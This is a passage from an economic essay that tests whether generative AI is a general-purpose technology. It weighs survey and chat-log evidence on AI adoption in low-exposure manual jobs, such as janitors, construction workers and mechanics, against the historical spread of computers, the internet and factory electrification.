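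In the American survey of August 2024, by contrast, adoption in the lowest broad group was 12.5%, nearly half the average of 28%. Differences in country, wording and the way jobs are grouped could each explain part of the gap between the two surveys, and so could false answers. If 10% of American non-users had wrongly said yes, the true rates would be about 2.8% in the lowest group and 20% overall. The lowest group would then be at a seventh of the average, close to the European figure. A uniform error of 10% is probably too high, but the comparison suggests that the online panel makes adoption in the lowest group look higher than it is.

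Across countries, average adoption and the strength of the link between exposure and use have a correlation of 0.89. Henseke concludes that workers in exposed occupations drive the higher national rates. But low-exposure workers in those countries may not be falling behind in relative terms. Suppose adoption is 1% in low-exposure jobs and 5% in high-exposure ones in one country, and 4% and 20% in another. The gap is four times as large in the second country, but in both countries the low-exposure rate is one-fifth of the high-exposure rate.

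In Kosovo and Montenegro, adoption is moderate and varies little with occupational exposure. This pattern could arise because the technology has spread evenly through the economy or because respondents misunderstood the question. Misunderstanding seems more likely in countries where fewer workers use computers.

British data suggest that AI use rises with exposure, but they don't give a precise adoption rate for the least exposed jobs. Henseke and colleagues report that 24% of British workers used AI-enabled software by the second quarter of 2024. Workers whose jobs were one standard deviation more exposed had a predicted probability of use 12 percentage points higher. If that effect applies at the average, the model's logistic curve implies adoption of about 14% one standard deviation below average exposure. But a logistic curve never reaches zero, so the model would imply some adoption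 in the least exposed jobs even if no one in them used AI.

A South Korean survey has a more useful design for this purpose. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers online in May and June 2025 for the Bank of Korea. They recruited extra people from small occupation groups, including skilled farm workers and machine operators. An occupation with 16 times as many workers as another got only four times as many respondents, and they used weights to correct for this.

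In the Korean study, 51.8% of workers had used generative AI for work at some point, and 37.4% had done so in the previous week. Adoption was markedly lower among service, sales and manual workers, and it rose with a Felten-style exposure score. But when a regression compared workers in the same occupation with similar education, age and income, physical workers were only 2.8 percentage points less likely to use AI than other workers, and this difference was borderline statistically significant. The large gap between occupations in Korea may therefore be due as much to the characteristics of manual workers as to the work they do.

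### Where the claim passes and where it fails

The table compares adoption in each group with the average from the same survey. The American average of 45% is from May 2026, the last of the four pooled waves, so the true ratios for the pooled figures are probably slightly higher than the table shows.

| Group | Adoption | Average | Share of the average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US production workers, last four waves | 35.9% | 45% | 80% | Pass |
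| US construction and extraction, last four waves | 33.4% | 45% | 74% | Pass |
| US personal care and service, last four waves | 24.9% | 45% | 55% | Narrow pass |
| US occupation with no exposed tasks (fitted) | 15–20% | 45% | 33–43% | Borderline |
| US janitors | 13.8% | 45% | 31% | Borderline |
| US housekeepers | 11.3% | 45% | 25% | Fail at a third, pass at a tenth |
| Europe, least exposed fifth, 2024 | 1.5% | 12% | 13% | Fail at a third, pass at a tenth |

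Generative AI passes the adoption test in broad manual occupational groups in the United States under every standard, although supervisors and inspectors probably account for some of the adoption. Supporters of the general-purpose claim could reasonably add that no accounting package would reach a third of construction workers.

In the large low-exposure occupations, the result depends on the standard applied and on the survey's error rate. Reported adoption among janitors and stockers is close to a third of the average. If 5% of non-users wrongly say they use generative AI, the average falls to 42% and the janitors' rate to 9%, less than a quarter of the average. A plausible number of careless answers could therefore cut the janitors' rate by a third, so it would be hard to persuade a sceptic with that rate.

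The European result passes only the lenient tests, and it comes from the better sample. It is also the oldest result in the table, based on interviews from 2024, when national adoption was much lower, so it is better evidence about that year than about today.

No adoption rate has been published for the jobs at the very bottom of several exposure rankings, such as dishwashers and construction helpers. Bick and colleagues could probably calculate one from the survey answers they already have. If the lowest-ranked jobs together employ 2% of American workers, the four survey waves include about 280 people who do them. A pooled adoption rate of 12% would then have a margin of error of about four points. That is small enough to distinguish 12% from the 5% that false answers alone might produce, but not from the more cautious floor of 10%.

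## Checking how deep the use goes

About a third of American construction and production workers say they use generative AI for their jobs. This would be stronger evidence that it is a general-purpose technology if they used it to work out why a machine had stopped than if they used it to polish an email to the foreman. It would also matter whether they used it all day or once a month. Two research groups have studied this and both call the use "shallow", but they mean different things by the word, and neither is referring to the time people spend with a chatbot.

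### Widespread but shallow

Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow" based on adoption rates for occupations and for detailed tasks. The table covers occupations and tasks with at least 20 respondents in the four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, and gives more weight to larger occupations and more common tasks.

| Adoption rate | Share of occupations | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
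| Under 10% | 0.8% | 25.7% |
| 10% to 20% | 17.9% | 31.2% |
| 20% to 50% | 41.2% | 40.2% |
| 50% to 70% | 24.2% | 2.8% |
| Over 70% | 15.7% | 0% |

AI use is widespread but shallow: adoption exceeds 20% in about 43% of tasks, but exceeds 50% in fewer than 3%. Adoption exceeds 70% in nearly a sixth of occupations, but not in any task. For example, 81% of computer programmers use AI, while the most-assisted task in the survey, reading documents for technical information, reaches only 61%. In high-adoption jobs, different people use AI for different parts of the work.

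The tasks with no AI users in the sample include driving trucks, collecting specimens and inspecting electrical systems for defects. The last is more surprising, because a chatbot can at least suggest what a fault might be. Recording service or repair work also has no users, even though it is plain paperwork. But finding no users in a small sample doesn't mean that nobody uses AI for the task. If 5% of the people who do a task use AI for it, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no users.

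Whether someone uses AI for a task depends more on the worker than on the task. The task explains about 11% of the variation in use, and the task and the individual together explain 44%. Age, education, race and sex explain very little of the difference between workers. So in a manual occupation with 15% adoption, a few people probably use AI for several parts of the job, while a large majority do the same work without it.

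### Hours assisted and hours saved

None of these rates measures how much time people spend using generative AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming publish quarterly estimates on FRED of the share of all working hours that people spend actively using it. They ask people who used it for work in the previous week whether they did so on one workday, more than one or every one, and whether they used it on those days for less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. People who did not use it for work that week are counted as spending zero hours on it.

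The answers give a range, and the published figure is its midpoint. Someone who works five days and reports 15 minutes to an hour on "more than one" of those days could have used AI for anywhere from half an hour to four hours. The midpoint is 2.25 hours, or 5.6% of a 40-hour week.

In May 2026, AI assisted 4.6% of work hours in production occupations and 15.1% in computer and mathematical ones. Dividing each figure by the share of workers in those occupations who use AI gives a rough estimate of how much of a user's work week involves AI. The estimate is slightly low because some people who say they use AI for their job had not used it that week.

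| Group | Period | Workers using AI | Hours assisted | Hours assisted per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | May 2026 | 37.9% | 4.6% | 12.0% |
| Computer and mathematical | May 2026 | 77.6% | 15.1% | 19.5% |
| Production | Last four waves | 35.9% | 4.9% | 13.7% |
| Computer and mathematical | Last four waves | 73.4% | 11.8% | 16.0% |

In a 40-hour week, the May figures come to 4.8 hours for a production worker who uses AI and 7.8 hours for a computer worker who uses it. Computer workers are about twice as likely to use AI, but the gap in hours between users in the two groups is much smaller, and it nearly closes over four waves.

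It is hard to believe that factory workers who use AI spend almost as much of their week on it as software developers do. Factory supervisors, who are counted in the production group, probably explain some of this result. Careless answers could explain much more. Someone who ticks "every workday" and "more than four hours" counts as using AI for about 30 hours of a 40-hour week. If 2% of production workers ticked both without reading the question, they would account for 1.5 points of the group's 4.6%. Removing them would lower the May ratio for production from 12% to about 8.5%. Removing the same share of careless answers from computer workers would lower their ratio only from 19.5% to 18%.

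Cleaners are a harder case for the general-purpose claim. In data from Bick and colleagues, generative AI assisted 0.8% of work hours in building and grounds cleaning in May 2026, or about 18 minutes per worker per week. The share jumped to 5.2% in February 2025 and was back at 0.8% three months later, so a single survey wave is weak evidence. Apart from that spike, the share has never risen above 1.5%.

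The relative standards for adoption also apply to AI-assisted hours. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, AI assisted 6.3% of all American working hours in the second quarter of 2026. The share for production workers was 72% of that average, which passes the strictest standard. The share for cleaners was 12% of the average, which passes only the standard set at a tenth of it. The result for housekeepers' adoption was much the same.

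Time saved with AI is less than time assisted by it. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, people who used AI in the previous week estimate how many extra hours they would have needed without it. In May 2026 the savings were 1.6% of all hours in production and 1.3% in construction and extraction, compared with 2.2% nationally. Averaged over all workers, that is about 38 minutes a week in production and 30 minutes in construction. Among AI users alone, the average is roughly 100 minutes in production and 90 minutes in construction.

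Respondents have to guess how much longer their week's work would have taken without AI, and they answer in brackets that stop at "more than 4" hours. The estimates are steady in construction, where the figure has stayed between 1.1% and 1.4% in all seven waves since November 2024. Production workers report saving about 21 minutes for every hour they spend with AI, almost exactly the national figure. If these answers are accurate, manual workers who use AI save about as much time per hour of use as other workers do, but have fewer hours in which it helps.

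The newest national figures are a little lower. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on the same survey, reports that work adoption fell from 45% in May 2026 to 40.5% in August. In August, 5.3% of hours were assisted and 2.1% were saved. The fall in adoption is bigger than sampling error would usually produce. Either some people stopped, or the August wave drew a different mix of panel members. February's mix may have pushed adoption up.

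### What Google's logs add

Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, studied 14.65 million exchanges with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. The exchanges came from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, and unpaid use of the interface that connects programmers' own software to Gemini. Software removed identifying details, separated work from other uses, grouped similar exchanges, and matched each group to occupations and tasks in O*NET. Only about 14% of the exchanges concerned work.

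Iscenko and colleagues counted an occupation as using Gemini if they saw at least 50 people worldwide using it for that occupation's tasks. By that measure, Gemini reached 68% of occupations, which employ 88% of American workers. They counted a task if at least 25 people worldwide used Gemini for it. In 29% of occupations, no task met that minimum. In the rest, the median share of tasks that met it was 21%.

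The 21% measures how much of an occupation's work has appeared in the logs at all. *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026), the company's own summary, states that in a typical job people use AI for only about 21% of tasks, and PYMNTS's *Blue-Collar Workers Turn to AI, One Photo at a Time* reports that workers use it for about 21% of their tasks on average. The data can't show that, because the tasks counted for an occupation may come from different people. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, and four of them have 25 users each, all different people. Its score is 20%, although each user brings Gemini only one task in 20.

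It also depends on the size of the sample. With 30 million exchanges instead of 15 million, more tasks would reach 25 users even if nobody changed their behaviour. The same goes for the 68%, and 50 people worldwide is a very low bar for calling an occupation a user. (The real number of users is higher, since the sample covers only part of Gemini's traffic, but nobody outside Google can say by how much.)

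The occupations with no task above the minimum include stockers and order fillers, fast food cooks, refuse collectors, and police patrol officers. Yet 14.8% of stockers reported using generative AI in the survey by Bick and colleagues. Some may use another company's chatbot, some may have asked for help with a message that the software classified under an office job, and some may have wrongly answered yes.

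The logs can also miss use in occupations where it is common. Special education teachers are among the heaviest unexpected users in the survey, at 70.9%, yet in Google's data middle-school and preschool special education teachers are among the occupations with the smallest share of tasks above the minimum. O*NET splits these teachers into several small occupations, and much of what they ask about looks like any other teacher's work. Logs will therefore tend to understate how deeply small or finely divided occupations use AI.

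Iscenko and colleagues also have data from only one company, so they can't see chats with ChatGPT or Claude. They exclude paid business use of Gemini's programming interface and the AI inside Google's own office software, so a builder whose firm pays for an AI estimating tool would be missing. The minimums count people worldwide, while the 88% uses American employment. A trade could therefore qualify because of users in India or Brazil, and all its American workers would then be added to the total. A finished conversation also doesn't show that the advice was good.

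Manual tasks make up 28% of the tasks in O*NET but only about 5% of the work exchanges in the Gemini logs. Even in those exchanges, people overwhelmingly wanted to look something up or learn how to do the task, and seldom asked Gemini to complete it from start to finish. This is roughly consistent with a low exposure score, since the person still does the manual work, perhaps a little faster or with fewer wrong guesses.

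### Quotes, faults and foremen

A worker in a low-exposure occupation who reports using generative AI may be using it for paperwork of a kind found in any job, or for the manual work itself, such as diagnosing a fault from a photo. The worker may also be a supervisor or run a one-person business, and so do office work on top of the manual work. These cases overlap, since a self-employed roofer who writes quotes with ChatGPT has that paperwork because they are self-employed. No published source measures how common each case is, but there is some evidence on all three.

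For paperwork, the most direct figure comes from a 2025 survey by Houzz, a company that sells software to builders and designers. Building Design+Construction's *More than one-third of construction professionals are using AI* (2025) reports that administrative work, such as note-taking and editing documents, was the most common use, at 47%. Early adopters said they saved three or more hours a week, about twice what construction workers who use AI report in the FRED data. The Houzz respondents answered for their businesses, so they probably include many owners and managers and few employees who work on site. Houzz also has an obvious commercial interest in the results.

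The task data from Bick and colleagues only partly support the paperwork explanation. In occupations where obtaining formal documentation or authorisation is a main task, 45.5% of people use AI for it, against 9.3% predicted from exposure. But for estimating project or operating costs, the one exposed task in a roofer's job, the rate is only 10.7%, against a predicted 27.8%. For recording repairs, it is zero. These rates cover everyone who does the task, including engineers and managers, so the rate among tradespeople could be quite different.

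The survey's task lists and the chat logs both tend to miss paperwork done by manual workers, such as the roofer's emails and price quotes. Bick and colleagues could estimate what is missing by comparing, for each manual occupation, the share of workers who use AI for the job with the share who tick at least one listed task. A large gap would suggest that workers use AI for paperwork that O*NET doesn't list.

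Google's data offer the best evidence of help with core manual work. Over ten thousand conversations matched the work of automotive technicians and mechanics, and they concerned testing components, rewiring, and inspecting parts for wear. In that occupation, 83% of tasks are manual. Industrial machinery mechanics asked Gemini thousands of questions about test results and error messages. This kind of use is common enough to be real, but it is a very small part of what people do with Gemini, since ten thousand conversations is about 0.07% of the sample.

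Some of the conversations attributed to mechanics may come from car owners. Most of the sample is non-work use, and an owner asking about a warning light writes much the same message as a mechanic would. If owners had 100,000 such conversations and the software misclassified 5% of them as work, those would make up half of the ten thousand attributed to mechanics.

Google also reports that automotive technicians use images or video in their work conversations at more than twice the average rate, and its summary extends the finding to manual and technical trades generally. PYMNTS describes this as mechanics photographing worn bearings, which would be good evidence of core use. But Iscenko and Strand's summary defines the term as "using AI to create images or video". That definition would cover a garage owner who generates a picture for an advertisement but not a mechanic who uploads a photo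 of a cracked hose. The full report uses looser wording, referring to uses that "involve" images and video. Until Google separates uploaded pictures from generated ones, the figure is only weak evidence that mechanics use AI to diagnose faults.

Company examples show how generative AI can help with core work. *AI is helping blue-collar workers do more with less* (Lazzaro, 2025) describes a subsidiary of the tractor maker John Deere that uses language models to turn equipment error codes into plain troubleshooting tips. Another firm, BrightAI, lets field workers ask questions about sensor data by voice while their hands are busy. Its chief executive claims productivity gains of 20% to 30% for customers within six months, but that figure is hard to trust without knowing how the company measured it. Much of the other AI in Lazzaro's article, such as sprayers that tell weeds from crops, is not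 generative and so falls outside this test.

The survey evidence is mixed here too. Adoption for positioning tools or equipment is 34.1% against a predicted 9.2%, which is remarkable for a physical activity if the figure is right. Industrial electrical repairers report 73.2% adoption, yet adoption for inspecting electrical systems for defects is zero. Either the repairers use AI for something other than inspection, or one of these small samples is misleading.

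That leaves supervisors and the self-employed. *AI use at work slows even as power users lean in* reports Gallup figures showing that nearly seven in ten senior leaders use AI, compared with just over half of managers and four in ten employees who manage nobody. Those figures cover all kinds of work, but low-exposure fields show a similar gap. Food service supervisors are more than twice as likely to report using AI as fast food and counter workers.

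Supervisors and the self-employed could account for a good part of the construction rate, though probably not all of it. Suppose 10% of the construction group are supervisors or inspectors, 60% of whom use AI, and another 20% are self-employed, half of whom do. Together they would account for 16 points of the group's 33.4% average over the last four waves. About 25% of the remaining workers, employees in the trades, would still have to use AI for the group to reach that average. Supervisors have their own occupation codes, so anyone with the occupation-level data can exclude them, but separating self-employed roofers from employed ones requires the individual answers.

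### Does paperwork count?

Supporters of the general-purpose claim can argue that any productive use counts, as it does for the computer. The definition doesn't require people to use a technology for their job's main task, and other tasks matter too. A roofer who can't send a quote on time, for example, loses the work.

Sceptics reply that use in low-exposure occupations doesn't show that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nearly every occupation has a few office tasks, so any decent office tool will be used in nearly all of them. If a chatbot only helps roofers write quotes faster, they get a modest one-time gain, as with the light bulb.

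The model that Bick and colleagues use makes the size of that gain explicit. The productivity gain from AI in one task is

ω × *a* × *g*,

where ω is the task's share of the work and, as before, *a* is its adoption rate and *g* the gain for those who adopt. Suppose quotes and emails take up 5% of roofers' work, 30% of roofers use AI for them, and those who do become 50% more productive at them. The gain is 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.75%. If every roofer used AI and it doubled their productivity at paperwork, the gain would still be only 5%. Raising it further would take help with the other 95% of the job.

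Using generative AI for paperwork counts towards wide use, so the sceptics are wrong to exclude it. But they are right that it is weak evidence about which kind of technology generative AI is, because a good office tool would be almost as likely to produce the same pattern. In the earlier illustration, passing the test multiplied the odds in favour of the general-purpose claim by 1.8. If all the use in low-exposure jobs were paperwork, the multiplier would be close to 1.

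Use in core manual work would shift the odds much more, even at low rates. Suppose a general-purpose technology had a 50% chance of helping a noticeable share of mechanics find faults within a few years of its launch, and an office tool had a 5% chance. Solid evidence of such use would then multiply the odds that generative AI is a general-purpose technology rather than an office tool by ten. Google's ten thousand conversations are a start, but they can't show what share of mechanics look for this kind of help. A survey of a few hundred mechanics could, if it included questions about what they last used a chatbot for and whether it helped them find the fault.

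## Comparing with computers and electricity

Adoption of generative AI is 14% among janitors, well below the national average of 45%. Comparing it with the adoption of computers and electricity at a similar age helps show whether 14% is low for a young general-purpose technology. The comparison is fair only if the question, the unit and the starting year match. Computers come closest to meeting these conditions, because the US government surveyed workers about them six times between 1984 and 2003. Nobody ran a similar survey on electricity, so its history relies on counts of horsepower and wired buildings.

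### The same question, forty years apart

In October 1984 the Current Population Survey asked employed adults whether they directly used a computer at work. Kominski (1988) reported in *Computer Use in the United States* that 24.6% did, or about 24 million people. The Census Bureau included "directly" to rule out people such as managers who received a daily computer printout but never touched a keyboard.

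Bick and colleagues copied the question for generative AI but left out "directly", as the government did from 2001. A manager whose assistant drafts letters with ChatGPT could therefore say yes. They also first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, which could lower measured use. In 2024, the 25.5% who had not heard of it skipped the remaining questions and counted as non-users, though some of them may have been using it under another name.

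The samples differ more than the wording. The government surveys a representative sample of households, while the AI survey relies on paid volunteers. Mistaken answers could also have inflated the AI rates more. In 1984, only 2.6% of workers in farming, forestry and fishing said they used a computer, so very few non-users there can have said yes by mistake. The lowest rate for a broad occupation group in the 2024 AI surveys was about 15%, so many more non-users could have done so.

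With those caveats, the closest match is between 1984 and 2024. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, 25% of American workers aged 18 to 64 used a computer for their job. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT launched, about 27% used generative AI for theirs. In their February 2025 paper, Bick and colleagues described the two as equally fast. In the version published in *Management Science* in 2026, they conclude that generative AI spread faster at work than the personal computer did, partly because they have since raised their 2024 estimates.

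The 25% figure also overstates personal computer adoption, because the 1984 question covered computers of every kind. In finance, insurance and real estate, 60% of women used a computer, and Kominski mentions bank tellers and data keyers among the workers in that industry. Many of them probably used terminals connected to a central machine, a technology older than the IBM PC. If half of all computer users in 1984 used such terminals, personal computer adoption after three years was about 12%.

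### Where the clock starts

The IBM PC went on sale in August 1981, but the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 had been on sale since 1977. Bick and colleagues chose 1981 because the IBM PC was the first computer to sell more than a million units. They also disclose that they based their dates partly on ChatGPT's answers about each technology's first mass-market product. The Census Bureau's publications support either date. Kominski wrote that several brands of microcomputer were on the market by the late 1970s, while *The Growing Use of Computers* put the arrival of the small personal computer "nearly ten years" before its publication in 1991.

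The 1984 comparison depends heavily on the starting year chosen for computers. Computer use reached 25% in 1984, a gain of about 8 percentage points a year if counted from 1981 but less than 4 if counted from 1977. Generative AI use gained more than 13 points a year to reach 27% by late 2024.

Generative AI also has more than one possible starting year. OpenAI gave software developers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, in June 2020, and those developers are a reasonable equivalent of the computer hobbyists of 1977. A comparison that counts computer adoption from 1977 should probably count generative AI adoption from 2020.

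At a later milestone, the comparison depends heavily on the dates used. The claim on Harvard University's tracker is that generative AI reached about 44% adoption at work in a third of the time personal computers took. The tracker dates this to August 2026, but its own adoption rate for that month is 40.5%, so the table below uses the lower figure. *Access Denied* (Kominski and Newburger, 1999) puts computer use at work at 36.8% in October 1989 and 45.8% in October 1993. If use rose steadily between those dates, it passed 40.5% around June 1991.

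| Start for computers | Start for generative AI | Years for computers to reach 40.5% | Years for generative AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC, 1981 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 9.8 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Apple II and rivals, 1977 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 14.0 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| IBM PC, 1981 | GPT-3, 2020 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Apple II and rivals, 1977 | GPT-3, 2020 | 14.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |

Generative AI leads in every row, but by a factor of 1.6 to 3.8, so a headline such as "three times as fast" depends mostly on which dates are compared. Correcting for false answers would reduce the lead a little. If 5% of non-users wrongly said yes, the true rate of AI use in August 2026 was about 37%, and the ratio in the top row falls from 2.6 to 2.3.

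### The spread across jobs

For the low-exposure test, the distribution of users across occupations matters more than the speed of adoption. Bick and colleagues sorted workers into the same twelve occupation groups for both technologies and found that computer use in 1984 was much more concentrated than generative AI use in 2024. Computer adoption was above 50% in three groups and below 10% in two, while generative AI adoption was between 15% and 50% in every group.

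The two groups below 10% were almost certainly personal services and blue-collar work. In Kominski's tables, 5.8% of service workers used a computer, as did about 7% of craft, repair, factory and transport workers combined. These rates were a quarter and just under a third of the national average, so both groups would have failed a standard set at a third of the average. The group with the lowest use of generative AI was at more than half the average for that technology.

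The groups ranked similarly for the two technologies, but the correlation of 0.66 is loose, and with only twelve groups its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.90. Much of the mismatch comes from office staff. Women were more likely than men to use a computer at work in 1984 (29.6% against 21.6%) because so many were secretaries and clerks, who were among the earliest users. Men are more likely than women to use generative AI, and office staff use it less than their exposure implies. This is probably because employers bought word processors and told secretaries to use them, whereas workers have mostly taken up chatbots on their own initiative.

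Adoption rates by occupation no longer all fall within the range of 15% to 50%. Bick and colleagues now estimate that 55.9% of managers used generative AI in the third quarter of 2024. In *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) report that adoption in the surveys from February to August 2025 ranged from 19% in personal services to 63% in computing and mathematics. The lowest rate was still just over half the average, so generative AI remained more evenly spread across occupations than computers had been in 1984.

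False survey answers make any technology look more evenly spread, so generative AI's lead over computers may be smaller than it appears. If 10% of non-users in the 2024 surveys wrongly said yes, the lowest group's true rate was about 6%, or 30% of a corrected average of 18%. That is barely above the 25% for service workers' use of computers. If 5% did, the lowest group's rate was 46% of the average, and generative AI was still clearly more evenly spread. The claim that generative AI started out more general than the computer therefore depends on the online panel having answered reasonably honestly.

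### The low-use groups, 1984 to 2003

The government's 2001 survey sorted workers into the same six broad groups as in 1984, so each group's computer use can be compared over seventeen years. The 2001 rates in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002). The 1984 rates are Kominski's counts of users divided by all workers in each group. This method counts the roughly 5% who gave no answer as non-users, which is why the average is 23.2% rather than 24.6%.

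| Occupation group | 1984 | Share of 1984 average | 2001 | Share of 2001 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and professionals | 37.3% | 161% | 79.6% | 149% |
| Technical, sales and administrative | 36.9% | 159% | 67.2% | 126% |
| Precision production, craft and repair | 9.8% | 42% | 29.9% | 56% |
| Service | 5.8% | 25% | 23.3% | 44% |
| Operators, fabricators and labourers | 5.2% | 22% | 19.5% | 36% |
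| Farming, forestry and fishing | 2.6% | 11% | 19.1% | 36% |
| All workers | 23.2% | | 53.5% | |

The occupational groups ranked in the same order by computer use in 1984 and 2001. Use rose in every group, and proportionally it rose most among those with the lowest use. But the gap between managers and machine operators almost doubled, from 32 to 60 percentage points. About 48 million more people used a computer at work in 2001 than in 1984. The top two groups accounted for 80% of that increase, although the other four employed about 45% of workers in 1984.

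Growth also slowed before the low-use groups caught up. Computer use at work rose by more than 2 percentage points a year from 1984 to 1993, then by about 1 point a year until 2003, when it reached 55.5%.

The Digest of Education Statistics' *Percent of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers* (2004) gives a more detailed breakdown for the last ten years of that period.

| Occupation group | 1993 | 1997 | 2003 |
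|---|---|---|---|
| Service | 23.2% | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| Production | 21.8% | 23.7% | 29.6% |
| Transport and moving | 11.8% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Construction and extraction | 16.4% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 7.9% | 8.6% | 10.8% |
| All workers | 45.8% | 49.4% | 56.1% |

Only transport workers closed much of the gap, moving from 26% to 39% of the average. Construction workers were at 36% of the average in 1993 and 34% in 2003, and service workers stayed at about half. Bick and colleagues also describe early differences between occupations in computer use as "highly persistent" over the following decades.

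Two large changes in these series probably come from a new system of occupation codes, which put different people in the groups. The Digest also reports that computer use among installation and repair workers rose from 12.6% in 1997 to 42.0% in 2003, but a real tripling in six years is hard to believe when use among builders barely changed. In farming, computer use appears to have fallen from 19.1% in 2001 to 11.0% in 2003, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons who used a computer or the Internet at work*. Over those two years the group shrank from 3.5 million workers to 1.3 million, because most of the people in the old group, probably including those who ran farms, were now counted elsewhere.

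The surveys also understate how far computing had reached into manual work. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) describes how computer-controlled machine tools took over routine jobs such as cutting valves. Machinists who ran these tools might not have told an interviewer that they used a computer. The surveys that Bick and colleagues use for computers end in 2003, four years before the first iPhone, so they can't show whether roofers caught up once smartphones arrived.

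### Which standards would the computer have passed?

Most economists accept the computer as a general-purpose technology, so its record is a way to check the standards for the low-exposure test.

The strictest relative standard is half of average adoption. Computers fell short of it in all four low-use groups in 1984 and in three of them in 2001, twenty years after the IBM PC. A standard that computers could not meet after two decades is too demanding for a four-year-old technology. Under a standard of one third, computers fell short in three groups in 1984 and narrowly passed in 2001. Under a standard of one tenth, they passed in both years, though only narrowly in farming in 1984.

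This makes some of the weaker results for generative AI look less damaging. Housekeepers' adoption of generative AI is about 25% of the average, the same ratio as for service workers' use of computers in 1984. The service worker category is much more favorable to adoption, since it also includes police officers, dental assistants and childcare workers. Kominski doesn't give a separate figure for housekeepers, but very few can have used a computer at work that year.

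A low adoption rate in some jobs a few years after launch therefore doesn't rule out a technology as general-purpose. By the same measure, computers in 1984 looked less general than generative AI does now, unless the rate of false answers is at the high end of the plausible range. But the computer's history doesn't support the idea that low-use occupations catch up by themselves. Supporters who explain a low rate among janitors by saying "it's early" are predicting that janitors will catch up, and the same prediction about construction workers and computers didn't come true in the first 22 years.

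The computer is also only one case, and economists chose it because it succeeded. Many technologies that never became general-purpose must have started with low adoption in manual jobs too. The comparison shows that a technology can start this way and still become general-purpose, but not how often that happens.

### The internet as a closer match

The internet is in some ways a better comparison than the computer, because many workers could start using it on a computer they already had. Bick and colleagues date its mass-market launch to April 1995, when commercial networks took over its traffic from the US government's research network. Their data do not separate internet use at work from use at home, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked about use at work in 2001.

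By September 2001, more than six years after that starting point, 38.4% of workers used the internet or email on the job. Generative AI passed that level in under four years. Internet use was also more concentrated in office jobs. Among operators and labourers, 8.4% used it (22% of the average), and among service workers, 11.9% did (31%). Construction and production workers use generative AI at about three-quarters of the average rate, and that figure would still be about two-thirds or more if one in ten non-users had wrongly reported using it.

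Smartphones probably explain much of this difference. In 2001, roofers could hardly check email at work, and their employers had little reason to buy them computers. Most workers already carried a connected device when generative AI arrived, so the earlier spread of smartphones and the internet partly explains its fast and even start.

### Electric motors in factories

Electricity took much longer to spread than any of these. Thomas Edison invented the light bulb in 1879, and twenty years later only 3% of American homes had electric lighting. Even in the early 1920s, electricity powered only half of American factory capacity. Deming and colleagues take these figures from Paul David's 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which made electricity the standard comparison for the slow gains from computers.

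The first electric motor went into a factory in 1884, but adoption was slow for the next fifteen years. David put electric motors at less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899. Warren Devine's 1983 article *From Shafts to Wires*, the classic account of the change, put the share at about 78% in 1929.

Devine explains the slow start by describing how factories worked. A steam engine turned a long iron shaft that ran under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. All the shafts had to keep turning even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown in the main shaft could stop the whole building. If turning the shafts took 30 horsepower and each machine took 3 more, running five machines would take 45 horsepower, with two-thirds of it wasted on the shafts.

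Factory owners electrified in stages:

1. They replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel and left the factory as it was.
2. They gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so that one department could shut down while another kept working.
3. They put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts altogether.

In the last stage, the factory building changed. Without heavy shafts, it no longer needed strong ceilings or several storeys stacked close to the engine. Owners could build on one floor, let in daylight, run cranes overhead, and place machines in the order that the product moved through them. Deming and colleagues write that an electrified factory could "spread out to accommodate a production line".

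David argued that this took decades partly because factory owners had little reason to scrap sound steam-powered buildings, so these layouts came mainly with new buildings and growing industries. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to design the new layouts. Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, and David linked roughly half of the jump to the growth in electric motors.

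Electricity's starting year is as hard to fix as the computer's. Electricity supplied half of factory power about 42 years after Edison's bulb, 37 years after the first factory motor, or 27 years after 1894, the starting date Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau chose in their 2005 survey *General Purpose Technologies*. They start the computer's era in 1971, the year of Intel's first microprocessor, which would put the 1984 survey 13 years in. Jovanovic and Rousseau also found that electricity spread more broadly across industries than information technology did, so computers look less general in that comparison too.

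### Doubts about the electrical precedent

In a 2014 article, Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou compared the use of electric power in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. The countries did not show similar productivity gains as their factories converted, although they should have if electrification reliably raised productivity after a delay. The American surge of the 1920s may have owed a good deal to conditions in America at the time, which weakens any rule that productivity gains arrive about forty years after a general-purpose technology.

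Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas asked in 2004 whether electricity was a general-purpose technology, using American companies' patents from the 1920s. If it was, they reasoned, later inventors in many fields should have cited electrical patents heavily. The electrical patents were broad and original when granted, but later received fewer citations than patents in other fields, and from a narrower range of technologies. Patent citations are an imperfect record of influence, since a furniture maker who rearranged his workshop around electric motors probably patented nothing. Still, if electricity does poorly on a reasonable test, a mixed result for generative AI is less surprising.

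These doubts are mainly about the timing and size of the gains from electricity. They matter less for how widely it was adopted, which is what the low-exposure test measures, because nobody disputes that electric motors ended up in nearly every kind of factory.

### Horsepower and people

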